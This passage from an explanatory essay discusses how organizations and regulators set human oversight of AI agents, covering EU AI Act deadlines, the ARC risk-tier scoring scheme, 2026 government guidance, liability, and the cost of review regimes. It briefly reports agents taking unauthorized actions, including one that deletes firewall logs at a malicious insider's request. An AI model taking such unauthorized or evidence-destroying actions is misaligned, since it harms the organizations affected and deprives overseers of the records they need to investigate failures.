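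For remote biometric identification, the act adds a rule based on consequences. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently missed 20% of false matches, both would miss only 4%, but the real share is probably higher because a convincing lookalike is likely to fool both of them.

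The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for Annex I systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

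Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. An update can change which tasks a system does badly without any redesign of the product around it, so providers and regulators may well disagree about which updates count as significant.

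### An autonomy level inside a risk score

Companies need something more specific than "commensurate". Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, turn an agent's autonomy level and other properties into one of three risk tiers. (Their scheme is separate from the robot proposal that is also called ARC.)

An organization first assigns its agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. The organization then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, authority to act, the scale of possible harm, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. The agent is high risk if it is at Level 5 or scores 3 on any dimension. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2, and low risk if all twelve scores are 1.

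Liu and colleagues also calculate the average score and say that it helps separate medium from low risk. It can't, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier. Apart from borderline cases, which Levels 3 and 4 can raise to medium, the tier of an agent below Level 5 is just its highest score:

$$T = \max(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_{12})$$

Using the maximum score stops safe features from hiding a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that only advises people but handles regulated data. Its average score is 1.42, but it scores 3 for data sensitivity, so it is high risk. They argue that organizations should accept the extra controls because finding such a property early lets developers build protections around it.

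None of the twelve dimensions measures how often an agent is wrong. An agent that fails 20% of the time gets the same tier as an otherwise identical one that fails 0.1% of the time, and an uneven agent gets one tier for all its work. This matters less for many of the controls that Liu and colleagues attach to the tiers, such as audit logs, an off switch and outside validation, because an organization normally applies those to a whole system. But a reviewer can't tell from the tier which outputs to read.

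The tiers are also coarse. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents: four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types is medium risk.

One of Liu and colleagues' scores shows how much an agent's risk tier can depend on who scores it. They describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, but give them 1 for authority to act, which their scoring guide reserves for agents that only read or advise. The guide gives full authority over transactions a 3, which would move these agents from medium to high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that a tier describes an agent only at the time of scoring, and they ask organizations to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

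### Government guidance on AI agents

Government guidance from 2026 bases oversight of agents mainly on the consequences of their actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

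An example in the guidance shows why it helps to classify actions as well as tasks. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, and deleting the logs destroys evidence. An organization that classified only the task, as routine patching, would have allowed the deletion. The agencies would require a person to approve any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it.

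The agencies also recommend setting agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. But they explain elsewhere that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, not to recognize questions beyond their knowledge. An agent trained this way may not detect the uncertainty that should make it stop. The agencies therefore also suggest outside checks, such as a second agent that compares new tasks with the organization's policy. This should help most when the two agents have different weaknesses.

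In January 2026, Singapore introduced a framework for AI agents (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, the agency that developed it, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of human oversight, because people tend to over-rely on capable agents. These audits are useful because people may keep approving requests after they have stopped reading them.

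Australia added rules on AI agents to its technical standard for government AI in June. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) said in its announcement that different uses need different levels of control and oversight. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to keep a person either in the loop, where the work waits for human decisions, or on the loop, where the person watches and can step in. Its suggested measures include human review at key stages and a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

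Official advice is still changing. DIGIT reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice after several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions, and that formal guidance will replace it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

None of this guidance uses a single label to set the oversight for every task. "Low-risk" can still end up being used that way if an organization applies it to an agent once and never reviews it. Consequences are also easy to underestimate when an error can spread. Two swapped figures in the medical team's table are trivial to correct the same day, but if they are found later, doctors may already have changed what they prescribe. The cybersecurity agencies' scheme covers reliability under "likelihood", which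 an organization can't estimate without knowing which tasks the agent does badly, and organizations often don't know this.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests a way to act on new information about weak spots. Public bodies would classify each use of AI by type of risk, sector and reversibility of error, and would agree in advance on what triggers a response. For example, a certain pattern of incidents would automatically lead to stricter review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the framework, but agreeing on triggers in advance at least means that public bodies don't have to debate whether the first failures matter after they happen.

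### Who is responsible for a weak task that nobody recognized?

Suppose an AI system makes a seriously damaging error on one of the tasks in the illustration that nobody realized it does poorly. No reviewer had a chance to catch the error, because nobody sent the task for review.

Under the EU rules, responsibility depends on what the provider and the deployer (the organization using the system) knew. The provider must make the system's relevant limitations understandable. The deployer's duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. A provider that hid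 a known weakness has failed in its duty, as has a deployer that ignored a warning. But if neither knew of the weakness, both may have met these duties until the damage revealed it, and the duties don't determine who pays for that damage.

Australia's standard sets a simpler rule for government agencies, which must make a human accountable for decisions resulting from their AI agents. The standard suggests that this should apply even when an agent decides autonomously over many steps. Xavier similarly argues that governments can't pass public responsibility to their vendors. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, the British competition authority's March guidance holds businesses to the same consumer law whether they deal with customers through people or AI agents, so a business can't escape that law by blaming an agent for a mistake.

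With these answers, the injured person knows whom to approach, but the accountable person may still have been unable to prevent the failure. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when several parties are involved in developing and using an agent. The cybersecurity agencies describe a payment that several agents handled in turn, where incomplete logs make it hard to tell which one caused the error. An employee who is made accountable for such a system without the means to find its weak spots is in the position that Canellas and Haga criticized in cars, where the person takes the blame for whatever the engineers couldn't automate.

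It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. Reviewers would answer for errors they could have seen in work they reviewed, and providers for weaknesses they knew about and didn't disclose. Whoever chose the rule for assigning oversight would answer for the work that never reached a reviewer. Manheim and Homewood propose documentation that would make this division easier to apply. For each method of supervision, the organization records the risks it covers, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail, and when somebody will reassess it. After a failure, investigators could see whether the organization had relied on staff to recognize tasks the AI system does poorly, and whether it had ever tested that they could.

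The owner of the rule can test it by sampling the work that nobody reviews. In the illustration, when people recognize half of the weak tasks, the unreviewed work fails 1.15% of the time. A random sample of 500 tasks would contain about six failures, of which reviewers would find four or five. If people recognized all the weak tasks, reviewers would expect to find none or one. The sample costs 1,000. If the failures have enough in common for people to recognize the missing half of the weak tasks, the organization saves 0.70 per task and recovers the cost of the sample in about 1,400 tasks. A regulator can easily check whether an organization took such a sample, but would find it much harder to establish what the organization should have known.

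### The case for coarse labels

Although a map can save a lot, a single label for a whole system may still be a reasonable choice because it costs much less to produce. If the tests needed to draw the map in the illustration cost 10,000, the organization needs about 7,100 tasks to recover the money. If it switches to a new model every 5,000 tasks and has to repeat the tests each time, it will never recover their cost.

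A label is also easier to audit than a rule based on task type. An inspector can check the logs to see whether an agent acted without approval. To audit the rule, the inspector has to judge whether staff were right to classify each of several thousand tasks as routine.

People can also get around detailed rules by reclassifying tasks. A team with a deadline has a reason to decide that today's task is a type the system does well, and the difference is often too unclear for anyone to prove them wrong. If the system's label requires review of everything, the team can't avoid review by reclassifying a task. EASA's advice against dividing a system into small functions before classifying it guards against the same problem.

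In the illustration, the cautious label, which means reviewing everything, costs only 0.33 more per task than reviewing nothing. If weak tasks made up slightly more than 12% of the work instead of 10%, reviewing everything would cost less. An organization unsure of its mix of tasks might reasonably accept the extra cost for safety.

But this assumes that reviewers stay alert. When they review everything, they see a failure in about one task in 48, compared with one in five when they review only the weak type. If boredom cut the share of failures they catch from 80% to 50%, reviewing everything would cost about 3.05 per task, nearly 50% more than no review at all.

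A team can also treat a label as a starting point and relax oversight only with evidence. This is close to the "graduated autonomy" that the cybersecurity agencies recommend, in which an organization gives an agent more independence in stages and takes it back after failures. At first, a person would review everything the agent does. When a failure costs 100, review is no longer worthwhile once the failure rate is below 2.5%. Because reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the team would need to review about 150 tasks of one type without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The strong type would pass this test about nine times in ten, and the weak type almost never.

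Such a test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less oversight. It is less dependable when tasks the system does poorly look like tasks it does well. If half of the weak tasks were mixed in with the strong type, the combined type would still pass about one time in four, so the team would have to keep sampling after it stopped reviewing everything.
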